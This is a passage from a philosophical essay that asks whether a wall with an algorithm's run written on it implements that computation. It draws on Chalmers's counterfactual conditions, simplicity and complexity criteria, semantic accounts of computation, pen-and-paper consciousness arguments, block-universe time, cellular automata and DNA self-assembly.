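A record of the inputs also avoids this problem. If somebody writes each input in a notebook as it arrives, we can count every possible list of inputs as the state that the counter would have reached by then. The list 0, 0 counts as 10, the list 0, 0, 1 counts as 00, and the list 0, 0, 0 counts as 11. If a list counts as 01 and a 0 arrives, the longer list counts as 10, as it should. All eight conditionals hold, so the notebook implements the counter, although nothing ever happens in it except that the list gets longer.

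Requiring the right outputs restricts the trick but doesn't stop it. Chalmers imagines a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and a second machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine is given a notebook and a dial, it implements the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it as long as we describe machines in this way. This result would also bring functionalism close to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just dispositions to behave. Any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would be mentally alike, provided that both carried a video camera and a dial.

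### States with separate parts

So far the states have been indivisible labels. Chalmers solves the problem by describing machines whose states have components, which he calls combinatorial-state automata. The counter is easy to describe this way because its state consists of a left cell and a right cell, and its two-line program already specifies what each cell does.

In Chalmers's final definition, a physical system implements such an automaton if we can divide its internal state into substates, each in its own region, and map these onto the automaton's components, and also map the system's inputs and outputs onto the automaton's. The system must then satisfy a strong conditional for every transition of the automaton. Whenever its substates and input map to the start of that transition, they must cause it to enter substates and produce an output that map to the result.

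The notebook can't meet this condition because it has no separate parts for the left and right bits. Suppose we give each cell its own notebook and record every input in both. The left notebook's list counts as whatever the left bit would be after those inputs, and the right notebook's list counts as whatever the right bit would be. This works as long as the lists match, but the cells must be able to vary independently. If the left notebook contains a single 0 and the right notebook is empty, both count as 0, so the combined state is 00, which should become 01 on input 0. Instead, the left list becomes 0, 0, which counts as 1, and the right list becomes 0, which also counts as 1, so the combined state becomes 11.

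To avoid such errors, each component would have to record the previous condition of all the others. With three components, the record in each one would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the system would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton of this kind has the corresponding causal structure.

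He admits that the definition is imperfect. The exploding systems are logically possible, and he thinks a good definition would exclude them, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. The rule about separate regions may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data to wherever there is space, so a component of the program's state has no fixed location. But without some such rule, anything that implements the automaton with indivisible states would also implement the one with components, and the notebook would again count as an implementation.

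Many physical systems implement more than one automaton, and everything implements the trivial one with a single state. In that weak sense people can choose how to describe a thing, but whether a description is true of it is an objective matter. Chalmers thinks it almost certain that Searle's wall doesn't satisfy the conditionals for Wordstar.

### Changing one mark

We can find out whether the written wall satisfies the conditionals for the counter without studying molecules. On the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, a counter that starts at 00 goes through the states 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. If we stop a real counter in its second state and change its left cell, so that it holds 11 instead of 01, the next 0 takes it to 00 instead of 10.

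If someone now repaints the left digit of the second patch so that it also shows 11, the third patch still shows 10. The wall then reads 00, 11, 10, 00, 01, but no input takes the counter from 11 to 10.

The result depends on where we make the change. If we change the third state from 10 to 11, the counter still goes to 00, because the next input is a reset. The fourth patch on the wall is also marked 00, so at this step the wall appears to behave like the counter. Chalmers requires a conditional for every entry in the transition table, so a match at a few entries isn't enough.

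The second and third patches are related only because both depend on the counter. If the counter had been in 11, the painter would have written 11 and then 00. But repainting the second patch would not change the third, just as correcting a misprint in one copy of a newspaper does not correct it in another. Chalmers's conditionals cover every way a state could come about, including repainting, so the wall does not satisfy them. Similarly, the rock in the sun is warmer at ten o'clock because the sun heats it, not because of its temperature at nine.

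We can also apply the test during the painting. Suppose one painter copies the states from a running computer, while another uses the transition table and a list of inputs to work out each new patch from the one before. If someone changes the second patch to 11 before the third is painted, the copyist still writes 10, but the second painter writes 00. So the second painter and the wall together were implementing the counter. Neither wall passes the test once the painting is finished, and the two look the same if nobody has changed a patch.

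Scheutz distinguishes what can be implemented on a thing from what is running on it. A counter can be implemented on a wall if someone does the painting. But no counter is running on the wall once the painting is finished, just as none is running on a notebook that its owner has put away.

The row of lamps in which each group sets off the next fails the test too. If somebody rewired the second group to show 11, the third group would still show 10. So it isn't enough for each state to cause the next. Which state comes next also has to depend on which state the system is in.

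A more basic problem with the painted transition table is that it shows all four labels at once. Chalmers's definition maps a system's physical states onto the automaton's states, so the system must be able to be in one of those states rather than another, and this wall never is. Whether or not the failed conditionals matter to consciousness, they are a good reason to deny that either wall implements the counter.

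### Plain mappings and hidden work

Other philosophers and computer scientists have tried to answer Putnam and Searle by restricting which mappings count. One proposal is to prefer simple mappings. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) measures the simplicity of an interpretation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it. For Putnam's rock, that program would have to describe seven collections of very slightly different physical conditions. The program for a chip can be much shorter, since it may only need to map low voltage to 0 and high voltage to 1.

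The written wall can be interpreted with an even shorter instruction, "read the digits from left to right." If simplicity were the only requirement, the wall might meet it better than a desktop computer, where virtual memory complicates the mapping. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, Millhouse (2018) argues that critics overstate this complication. He also treats implementation as a matter of degree and judges the simplicity of an interpretation relative to the complexity of the machine.

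But Millhouse requires more than simplicity. An interpretation must also pair each input to the abstract machine with an intervention in the physical system, and counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system. The requirement about counterfactuals excludes the wall. We could decide that painting a 1 after the second patch counts as the counter's reset input, but the third patch would still show 10.

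In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks instead at how much of the computation the mapping does. He discusses a waterfall that turns each of several initial states into a different final state. Suitable labels for these states can make the waterfall carry out any permutation or, with enough states, play chess. For example, if we label four initial states 00, 01, 10 and 11, and label the final states they lead to 01, 10, 11 and 00, the waterfall adds one, modulo 4.

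Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would have to translate the position on the board into an initial state of the water, then translate the final state back into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for every chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use it and needs about the same time and memory.

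Computer scientists had met the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The natural definition was that a problem is among the hardest if a polynomial-time program with access to a solver for it could solve all the others. But such a program can ignore the solver and solve the other problems itself, so every problem would count as one of the hardest. The usual remedy is to allow only a weaker translating program, for example one with very little memory. Aaronson draws the same lesson for the waterfall. The claim that it is equivalent to a chess program has content only if we can demonstrate the equivalence by a method too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall.

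The written wall easily passes this test, because turning a painted 01 into the state 01 takes hardly any work. A very simple program could translate the record of a long chess calculation into the states of the computer that performed it. The hard work went into producing the record. If the painter's copying counted as part of the encoding, the encoding would contain the whole computation, but that would be an objection to how the wall came about. If the same marks had appeared by accident, they would be just as easy to read, and the third patch would still not depend on the second.

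Searle's wall and Putnam's rock seem absurd as examples of computation because the mappings they rely on are contrived. But ruling out contrived mappings is not enough, because an algorithm written on a wall has a plain mapping and the wall still implements nothing of interest.

### Can a static wall be a dynamic system?

A more recent definition comes from physics. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) are interested in cells, brains, insect colonies and other things that scientists often describe as computing, though nobody built them as computers. An engineer decides in advance which voltages count as 0 and 1, but scientists have to find or impose a mapping for a cell, and more than one may fit. Wolpert and Korbel therefore look for all the abstract machines that a given system emulates. In the Complexity Science Hub's *From Laptops to Cells* (2026),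 Korbel describes the outcome as "an explicit mapping between an abstract computational device and a real dynamic system".

They define a dynamic system as a set of states, a set of times, and a rule f that gives the state at any later time from the state now. Going from noon to one o'clock and then from one to two must have the same result as going from noon to two directly, and if no time passes, the state must stay the same. The abstract machine is a dynamic system too, with its own rule g. For each abstract state y there is a set φ(y) of physical states that count as y, and the sets for different abstract states don't overlap. The physical system emulates the machine if, for every abstract state y and all times t and t′,

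f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

In words, if the physical system starts at t in any state that counts as y and runs until t′, it must end up in a state that counts as the one the machine would have reached. One of their examples is a computer made of billiard balls, in which the presence or absence of a ball at a certain place represents a bit, and collisions with other balls and carefully angled walls act as logic gates.

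The definition of a dynamic system doesn't require its states to change, so a wall on which nothing happens qualifies. Its rule leaves every state as it is, so f(t, t′, x) = x. The condition for emulation then becomes φ(y) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)). Since the sets for different abstract states don't overlap, this can hold only if g(t, t′, y) = y. The wall therefore emulates only machines that never change state, so it doesn't emulate the counter.

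Wolpert and Korbel discuss a case close to that of the wall, in which the mapping does computational work that should be counted. They note that people usually want to rule out encodings that already put the final result in the initial physical state, because the physical system would then only have to stay as it is. They would limit the time or memory that encoding and decoding may take, much as Aaronson limits the translating program.

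A defender of the wall could try to treat positions along it as times, since Wolpert and Korbel's times are just real numbers and positions can be too. Even if that is legitimate, f needs a value for every possible state at every position, including states that the painter never put there. We can find these values by repainting the patches. Whatever we paint on the second patch, the third still shows 10, so f(2, 3, x) is 10 for every x. The same goes for the other patches, and a rule of this kind does meet the conditions for a dynamic system. But the counter has to go from 11 to 00 at this step, whereas the wall goes to 10. So even when we read it from left to right as a process, the wall emulates a different machine, which goes on to show 10, 00 and 01 whatever state we put it in.

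## Whether a computation needs a purpose, a meaning or a reader

Many things that nobody calls computers meet the conditions that the wall fails. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, uses the example of a spin glass, a lattice of magnetic particles that influence one another and settle into a low-energy state as the lattice cools. Physicists applied the mathematics of this settling to networks of artificial neurons. One such network solves the puzzle of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. A lattice can have the same causal organisation as the network, so on Chalmers's definition both implement the same formalism. Yet the scientists who say that the network computes don't say the same of the lattice.

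Shagrir concludes that computing requires more than implementing a formalism. Chalmers could answer that the lattice does compute, under the right description, and that scientists have no reason to mention it. Shagrir admits that anyone is free to say this, but prefers an account that fits how scientists use the word "compute". That seems a fairly weak reason if we want to know what the lattice does rather than what people call it. Still, the two main proposals for what else computing requires are a purpose and a meaning. An inscription on a wall, unlike a rock, can easily have both.

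### What the wall is for

In the definition that Shagrir quotes, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate "vehicles" (physical variables or their values) by a rule that depends only on differences between parts of those vehicles. A chip's rule depends on the difference between high and low voltage, and a machine that used water pressure could follow the same rule. Digestion can't be transferred to a different medium in this way, because it consists of chemical changes to particular kinds of molecule.

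For Piccinini, a function is a stable contribution that a trait or an artefact makes to an organism's goals. The queens network has the function of processing states by rule because people use it for that, but the lattice has no such function. Piccinini's account also excludes Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial, because nobody's goals depend on which automaton it implements.

Suppose a teacher painted our wall to show students how a counter works. The wall serves this purpose by staying legible, and would serve it badly if the patches started to change. So the wall has a function, but not the function of processing anything. Declaring it a computer wouldn't give it that function, because a function has to be a contribution that things of that kind make, and no painted wall has ever helped anybody by counting. A broken calculator is arguably different, because other calculators of the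 same kind do help people by calculating, and Piccinini wants his account to allow for miscomputation.

Shagrir doubts that having a purpose is what separates systems that compute from systems that don't. A galaxy keeps itself stable, partly through geometrical relations that don't depend on what it's made of, so anyone who defines computation by purpose needs to explain why the galaxy's survival isn't a goal. Some researchers describe immune systems as computing and others don't, although both descriptions give the immune system the same contribution to survival. These disputes are about systems that change, and the writing on the wall doesn't change, so it doesn't count as computing whichever side is right.

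### What the wall means

Shagrir himself proposes that a computer's states must represent something, but he allows different kinds of meaning for different systems. A laptop's states get their meaning at least partly from the people who design and use the machine, while a brain's states presumably don't. He also accepts that a stomach could compute if somebody assigned numbers to its states and used it to solve equations, provided it met the other conditions for computing.

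The wall meets the requirement of meaning much better than the requirement of purpose. If the counter sits in a turnstile, its state 10 means that two visitors have come in since the last reset. The 10 on the wall means that the counter was in state 10, and a reader can easily take it to mean two visitors too. The wall also meets the requirement of meaning better than the spin glass, whose particles don't mean anything.

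But Shagrir requires meaning in addition to implementation, and the wall still lacks the counter's transitions. If meaning could replace those transitions, a handwritten ledger of visitors would compute too, because it represents the visitors even though it doesn't count them.

### A gate with two functions

Why should meaning matter to computation at all, if the transitions are there? The usual argument starts from a logic gate, a small circuit that combines two inputs into one output. *From Maps to Metabolism* takes a gate that puts out 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise 0 volts. What it computes depends on which voltage we read as 1, or "true":

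| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 0 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third and last columns describe the same physical gate. The third is the table for AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the last is the table for OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

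The same thing happens to our counter. If we read its low cells as 1 and its high cells as 0, it counts down through 11, 10, 01, 00, and a reset takes it to 11. The voltages alone don't determine whether it is counting up or down.

This example shows less than it seems to, though, because the two readings are isomorphic, as the ordinary counter and the Gray-code counter were. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns the table for AND into the table for OR, and the upward counter into the downward one. Anyone who counts isomorphic machines as the same will therefore say that only the names have changed.

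Shagrir has a better example, with gates that distinguish three voltage levels: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The first gate, P, outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, P is an AND gate. If medium and high both count as 1, it is an OR gate. The two readings differ in more than names, because the first groups medium with low and the second groups it with high.

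A second gate, Q, gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both inputs are low, and a medium output otherwise. If only high counts as 1, Q computes exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. If medium counts as 1 too, Q computes OR. Here no renaming can make the two readings match, because XOR gives each answer for two of the four input pairs, while OR gives one answer for three pairs and the other answer for one.

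Suppose both gates receive the same two inputs. If only high counts as 1, P and Q together add two binary digits, with P supplying the left digit of the sum and Q the right. When both inputs are high, P outputs high and Q outputs medium, which reads as 10, binary for two. If medium also counts as 1, the same outputs read as 11, and the device is a pair of OR gates. Both readings are correct for every input, so both satisfy Chalmers's strong conditionals.

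Shagrir argues that which of these computations the device performs in a given setting depends on what its states mean, not on the voltages alone. If low and medium outputs from P both stand for apples and high ones for oranges, P is an AND gate. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red makes no difference, because all that matters is which voltages share a meaning.

Several defenders of a non-semantic account reply that we needn't choose between AND and OR. The philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo identify P's computation with its three-level behaviour, and treat AND and OR as further descriptions of it. An awkward consequence of their view is that a two-level sensor and a three-level sensor could use the same AND function to do the same job and still perform different computations. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the three-level device can do more.

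Piccinini does choose, based on what the gate drives. If only a high output moves an arm, P is an AND gate. Shagrir answers that the arm may move a little on a medium output and a lot on a high one, so we still have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which is the original problem.

It seems simplest to say that P implements both functions, and that our interests determine which one is worth mentioning. Shagrir wouldn't call that a full account of computation, but he does regard implementation as entirely objective. On his view, meaning selects among the structures a device already has, so it can't add the counter's structure to a wall that lacks it.

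### Is all computation for an observer?

*From Maps to Metabolism* draws a much broader conclusion from its gate. To describe a thing as computing, somebody has to decide what counts as a state, an input or an output, and which physical changes count as steps. The paper argues that physical facts never settle these choices: "Computation does not happen in nature; it is described of nature". One of its examples is a chess program that could equally well control coloured lamps in an art installation. According to the paper, there is no fact about what the program is doing that is independent of the human practice it belongs to.

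*From Maps to Metabolism* argues that natural selection does not settle which computation a brain performs, because selection favours mechanisms that work, and a working mechanism can still fit several incompatible computational descriptions. This is a reply to Miłkowski, who defends the claim that brains are information-processing mechanisms in *Objections to Computationalism* and has attempted to base their computational functions on natural selection. The paper concedes that fewer and fewer functions remain consistent with a system as it grows more complex.

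On this view, neither the wall nor the computer computes in its own right. But the paper defines computation as a system's behaviour under an interpretation, and the wall has no behaviour to interpret, so an observer who described the wall as counting would still be wrong. The paper ties consciousness to metabolism and self-maintenance, which both the wall and the computer lack. It builds on Lerchner's argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. Lerchner likewise says that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution.

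Ma and Kanai agree that names are up to us. Lerchner points out that one person could read a changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth and another as stock-market prices, and Ma and Kanai grant that nothing about the voltage favours either reading. But they deny that grouping a system's states is equally arbitrary, because a grouping, unlike a name, can be wrong about the system. It predicts how the system will respond, and someone can test that prediction by intervening.

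Gate P shows the difference. Suppose an observer groups high and low together as "extreme" and calls medium "middle". Two extreme inputs then sometimes give an extreme output (high and high give high) and sometimes a middle one (high and low give medium). No truth table fits this behavior, so P doesn't compute any function of its inputs under this grouping, regardless of what the observer wants.

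Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require, among other conditions, that the present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group if a grouping is to belong to the system itself. The AND and OR groupings both meet this condition, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. It does show that the gate partly determines which groupings are available.

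Ma and Kanai call their position intrinsic computational functionalism. They argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, the relevant structure must stay the same when we rename its parts, and it must consist of variables that constrain one another and respond in characteristic ways to intervention. A bimetallic strip, which bends when it warms up, doesn't meet these conditions in their view. Its bending doesn't depend on anybody's labels, and it responds reliably to heat, but at that level of description it has only one variable, so there is no other variable for it to constrain.

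The wall falls much further short, since changing one patch has no effect on the others. Kanai and Ma similarly say that a static computer file containing a complete map of a brain's connections fails to realise the brain's dynamics physically. A longer file that included the brain's successive states would also be static, as would a wall with those states painted on it. In Kanai and Ma's view, whether a running computer would realise those dynamics physically depends on how its hardware and software are organised.

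So the two positions agree that the wall has no mind, but disagree about whether running the algorithm on a computer matters to having one. If computation needs an observer and minds are computations, then the observer's mind needs another observer, and so on without end. I could also change whether you are conscious by interpreting you differently (see Percy 2024, *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*). *From Maps to Metabolism* can avoid these consequences by denying that minds are computations, and Kanai and Ma can avoid them by denying that the relevant computations need an observer. Functionalists who think computation depends on an observer can't give either reply, because they accept both premises.

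The gate examples don't seem strong enough to support the sweeping conclusion. They show that we choose the names and that physics sometimes allows more than one grouping, but not that it allows any grouping we like. Ma and Kanai's argument has a weak point too, since they admit that scientists must first decide where a system ends and which interventions to consider. They argue that evidence can count for or against these decisions, not that the system fixes them.

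### Putting a person in front of the wall

Once somebody stands in front of the wall with a brush, the counter could be the wall, the person or both, depending on where we draw the boundary. Percy describes a similar choice, in which a blind user types a maths question into a laptop, and a robot reads the question from the screen, works out the answer and speaks it aloud. For the user, the laptop and the robot together do the computing, though somebody else might draw the boundary at the screen.

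Tampering with the wall narrows this down:

| What the person does | What follows if someone tampers | What implements the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Works out each patch from the last patch and the next input | Changing 01 to 11 makes the next patch 00 | Person and wall together |
| Copies the patches from a printout | The next patch is still 10 | Neither |
| Reads finished patches in order | The next patch is still 10 | Neither |
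| Uses rules on the wall to respond to new inputs | Changing a rule changes the responses | Person and wall together |

The first two people appeared earlier as painters. The first verdict holds only if the painter looks at the last patch before working out the next. If they keep the current state in their head and paint it only for show, changing the patch doesn't affect what they paint next. In that case, the person alone is the counter, and the wall only displays its state.

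The copyist carries out a trivial computation, which returns its input unchanged. The machine that produced the printout did the counting.

Someone reading the wall does go through a sequence of states, seeing 01 and then 10, but each state comes to them separately from the wall. A careful reader might also check the steps against the rules, which means calculating single transitions of the counter without running it. If somebody has changed the second patch to 11, the reader works out that 00 should come next, finds 10, notes the mistake and carries on from 10, whereas a counter would have carried on from 00.

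The person who uses the rules is like the one who kept a finger on the transition table. An ordinary computer divides the work in much the same way. Its memory holds the program and its processor carries it out, and a memory chip on a shelf doesn't run its program either. If the person memorized the rules and walked away, that person alone would be the counter.

In both cases where a person and the wall compute together, somebody has to read the marks because reading them is a step in the computation. If the painter mistakes a smudged 01 for 11, the next patch will be 00, but the same mistake by an outside observer changes nothing. The claim that computation depends on interpretation therefore needs care, since the interpreter may be part of the system.

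### Einstein in a book

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", in *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), describes a much larger version of the rule-follower. The characters imagine a book that records Einstein's brain, with a page of numbers for each neuron. To put a question to the book, a reader looks up which neurons the sound of the question would set off, works through the pages to find which neurons fire next, updates the numbers, and converts the result into speech. The reply should be the one Einstein would have given.

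A closed copy of this book is in the same position as the wall. It contains far more than a trace does, because a reader can use it to answer questions that nobody ever put to Einstein, but it produces no answers until somebody works through it. The reader needn't understand the answers, or even know German. So if there is any understanding of physics here beyond the reader's own, it has to belong to the reader and the book together.

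This is the "systems reply" to Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man produces Chinese answers by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. According to this reply, the whole room understands even if the man doesn't. Kanai and Ma would first ask whether the whole system responds to interference as a brain would. For example, changing the numbers on one neuron's page should affect later answers in the same way as damage to that neuron would. If the system met this standard throughout, they say, a critic would have to say what was still missing.

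*From Maps to Metabolism* requires the whole to be a living organism that produces and maintains its own parts. Combining the reader with the book doesn't produce such an organism, even though the reader is one. Adding something alive to a machine doesn't meet the requirement either. The paper cites a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with a culture of living rat neurons, which received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands. It reports that the robot showed no sign of understanding or of independent agency. The robot is a poor test of Einstein's book, though, because the culture wasn't organised like a whole rat's brain, let alone Einstein's.

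### Calculating by hand

Vasco's recent EA Forum post *The Pen and Paper Argument*, taken from a website that collects arguments for and against digital consciousness, raises the same issue. If running the right algorithm makes a computer conscious, then somebody could also produce consciousness by doing the algorithm's matrix multiplications on paper, though a thousand years of writing might produce only one second of experience. Vasco finds it unbelievable that any set of simple logical operations could be conscious, and so rejects computational functionalism.

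The post lists two replies a functionalist could give. The first is to accept the conclusion because true theories are often strange, but a functionalist who does this should be equally tolerant of strangeness in rival theories. The second is to add a condition, for example that the computation must be sufficiently concentrated in space and time. That would exclude the paper, but functionalism would lose some of its original appeal.

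A commenter, Toby, reverses the argument by applying it to the brain. If the brain obeys the known laws of physics, somebody with unlimited paper could simulate it too, and the simulation would express all your opinions. Toby finds it harder to deny that this simulated person is conscious than to accept that a calculation on paper might be. Vasco answers that recording a brain's state at the smallest physical scale would take about 2.84 × 10¹⁰¹ bits, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the universe. Toby replies that the original argument wasn't practical either, and that a coarser approximation would probably be enough.

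Vasco's main answer is that consciousness depends on the algorithm and its physical implementation rather than on behaviour, since a big enough lookup table could behave like a person with practically no consciousness. Vasco thinks that hand calculation reproduces a digital computer's algorithm but only the outputs of a human. Campero and colleagues note that functionalism can be a claim about outputs or about algorithms, so a functionalist who chooses algorithms can agree about the lookup table. The claim about humans is less convincing, because a calculation organised like Hofstadter's book would follow the brain neuron by neuron, and Vasco would need to explain why that reproduces only the outputs.

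This exchange is about somebody calculating, not a wall with finished writing on it. Calculating is a process in time, however slow, and each line depends on the lines before it. An early mistake spreads through the later results, and the calculation can change course if a different input arrives. A functionalist can therefore accept that the person with the pen might be producing a second mind and still deny that the finished pages have one.

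The pen-and-paper case is easy to confuse with the wall because we tend to picture only the paper. A stack of old sheets in a cupboard seems obviously unconscious, and a functionalist can agree. To test functionalism fairly, we have to imagine somebody still working out the next line.

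## Whether order in space can replace order in time

Somebody doing a calculation by hand writes the third line after the second, and on the finished page the third line is below the second. So far we have assumed that the difference between order in time and order in space matters. Someone who thinks the written algorithm is the same computation as the running computer can object that if time is only one more dimension, like length or height, then states ordered along a wall seem to have everything that states ordered in time have.

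### A computer in a block universe

On the block-universe view, past, present and future events all exist equally, across three dimensions of space and one of time. No moment is singled out as the present, and nothing moves from one moment to the next. Balashov (2018), in the book review *What Makes Time Special?*, points out that physics, including Newton's mechanics, doesn't need a moving "now" or a flow of time.

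The best-known argument for the view comes from relativity. Weatherall (2020), in *Essay Review of What Makes Time Special?*, credits it to Rietdijk and to Putnam, who also argued that rocks implement automata. According to relativity, two people walking past each other in the street disagree by several days about what is happening "now" in the Andromeda galaxy. Some event there is in the first walker's future but in the second walker's present. If whatever is present for the second walker is real, and the second walker is real for the first, then an event in the first walker's future is already real. Howard Stein replied in 1968 with a notion of becoming that relativity allows, but Balashov reports that most philosophers of time find it too different from the ordinary notion to be relevant.

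If the argument works, the running counter is also a fixed pattern, with 00 at one point along the time dimension, 01 a little further along, and 10 after that. The fact that nothing changes on the wall then can't be the whole difference between the wall and the computer, since the block containing the computer doesn't change either.

Even in a block universe, a thing changes by having different properties at different times, much as a road narrows by having different widths at different places. A running counter changes in this sense, but an algorithm written on a wall doesn't. Someone who thinks the wall computes can accept this and still ask why variation over time should count as computing when variation along a wall doesn't. Campero and colleagues describe their algorithm on the wall as purely spatial, but that doesn't explain what is special about time.

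### A run that also works sideways

Cellular automata are useful here because a picture can show a whole run. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with a rule that fixes each cell's next value from the present values of nearby cells. In Rule 90, the next value is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two neighbours. If c(i, t) is the value of cell i at step t, the rule is

c(i, t+1) = c(i−1, t) XOR c(i+1, t).

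We start with a single 1 in the middle of seven cells, count everything outside as 0, and write each new row under the last:

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With more cells and more rows, the 1s form a Sierpinski triangle, a pattern of triangles within triangles. In the table, height has taken over the job of time. But width can do the same job. If we XOR both sides of the rule with c(i−1, t), that term cancels on the right, because any value XORed with itself is 0. This leaves

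c(i+1, t) = c(i, t+1) XOR c(i−1, t).

So two adjacent columns determine the next one. Column 1 of the table is 0, 0, 0, 1 and column 2 is 0, 0, 1, 0. The formula gives 0, 1, 0 for the first three cells of column 3, which matches the table. The fourth cell would need a fifth row. One person could fill in the grid from top to bottom and another from left to right, and nobody could tell from the finished grid who had done it.

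The same grid shows one machine whose states are rows and another whose states are pairs of columns. If the right order in space were enough for a machine to run, both machines would be running on the wall at once, one vertically and the other horizontally. This is an awkward result for the view that order along a wall can replace order in time.

The history of a real machine running Rule 90 forms the same grid in space and time, so the sideways formula is true of it as well. But the machine computes each row from the one above it. If a fault flips cell 3 at step 1, the rows below change, but the other cells in that row don't. Both rules describe regularities in the machine's history, but only the downward rule also describes which cells depend on which. So even in a computer, a regular pattern along some direction doesn't show that anything happens along that direction.

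Not every automaton is so even-handed. In Rule 30, the new value is the left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR the right neighbour). Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, shows that two adjacent columns of Rule 30 fix the column to their left:

c(i−1, t) = c(i, t+1) XOR (c(i, t) OR c(i+1, t)).

This matters in cryptography because an attacker can use it to work back towards the key if somebody encrypts messages with a column of Rule 30. No such formula gives the cells to the right, because if a cell is 1, then "the cell OR its right neighbour" is 1 whatever the neighbour holds. For example, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 both put a 1 below the middle cell. We also can't choose the two starting columns freely, because if both cells in a row are 1, the one below the right-hand cell has to be 0.

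A Rule 30 grid therefore has a direction built into it. Any top row is allowed and determines everything below it, while working sideways is possible in only one direction, and only from suitable columns. This slightly strengthens the case that the wall is the same computation, because it answers the objection that choosing one spatial direction to stand for time is always arbitrary, but it doesn't show that anything runs in that direction.

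### Checking a run in any order

One proof in computer science lays out a machine's entire run in space. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that any problem whose proposed solutions a machine can check quickly can be translated into the question of whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The textbook version of the proof uses a table called a tableau. Each row records the complete condition of a Turing machine at one step, including the symbols on its tape, the position of its reading head and its internal state.

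The head moves at most one square per step, so the content of each cell depends only on the three cells nearest to it in the row above. The table is therefore a genuine run if the starting row is correct, the machine reaches an accepting state, and the machine's rules allow every window two rows high and three cells wide. A run of 1,000 steps uses roughly 1,000 squares of tape, so its table has about a million windows. The formula in the proof encodes the requirement that the rules allow all of them.

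The windows can be checked in any order, or all at once with an inspector for each. Whether a written run is correct therefore depends on how neighbouring marks fit together, not on time. Our Rule 90 grid needs 21 checks below its top row, and the counter's wall, with its inputs painted in, needs four.

This gives the defender a better argument than just appealing to a fourth dimension. In a block universe, the laws of nature are also conditions on how neighbouring regions fit together. If the wall and the computer's history each meet all their local conditions, the defender can ask what the computer has that the wall lacks.

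Some methods in physics resemble a tableau because they treat an object's whole path at once. Stepney (2014), in *Local and global models of physics and computation*, contrasts two ways of working out the path of a moving object. One starts from its position and velocity and calculates forward a moment at a time. The other takes its positions at the start and the end, considers whole paths between them, and picks the one for which a quantity called the action is stationary, meaning that slight changes to the path leave the action unchanged to a first approximation. Both describe the same motion, and in principle physicists can recast one as the other.

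However, stating a condition that finished runs must meet doesn't produce a run. In Stepney's example, a programmer can define a sorted list without saying how to sort one. A machine could meet the definition by trying every order until it found a sorted one, which could take as many as 3,628,800 tries for ten items, or it could use a more sensible method. Either way, a machine has to carry out steps to sort the list.

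The local conditions also hold for different reasons on the wall and in the machine, as with the painted transition table and the chip. A slip of the brush could have broken any of the 21 conditions on the Rule 90 wall, while a working machine must meet them, given how it is built and the laws of nature.

### Crystals that compute as they grow

The difference between a run and its record is easiest to see in an object that is first a run and then a record. In *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*, Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004) made Rule 90's pattern out of DNA. They built it from molecular tiles, each with four "sticky ends", short single strands that bind to matching strands on other tiles. A tile's two lower ends represent the inputs to XOR, and its two upper ends both carry the output. The abstract design needs only four kinds of tile, one for each line of the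 XOR table.

In the ideal version of this process, a tile stays in place only if at least two of its ends match, because one match is too weak to hold it. The pattern grows from a row of DNA that encodes the input. No tile can settle until both tiles below it are in place, and only one kind of tile fits each gap, so the pattern comes out the same even though the tiles arrive in no particular order.

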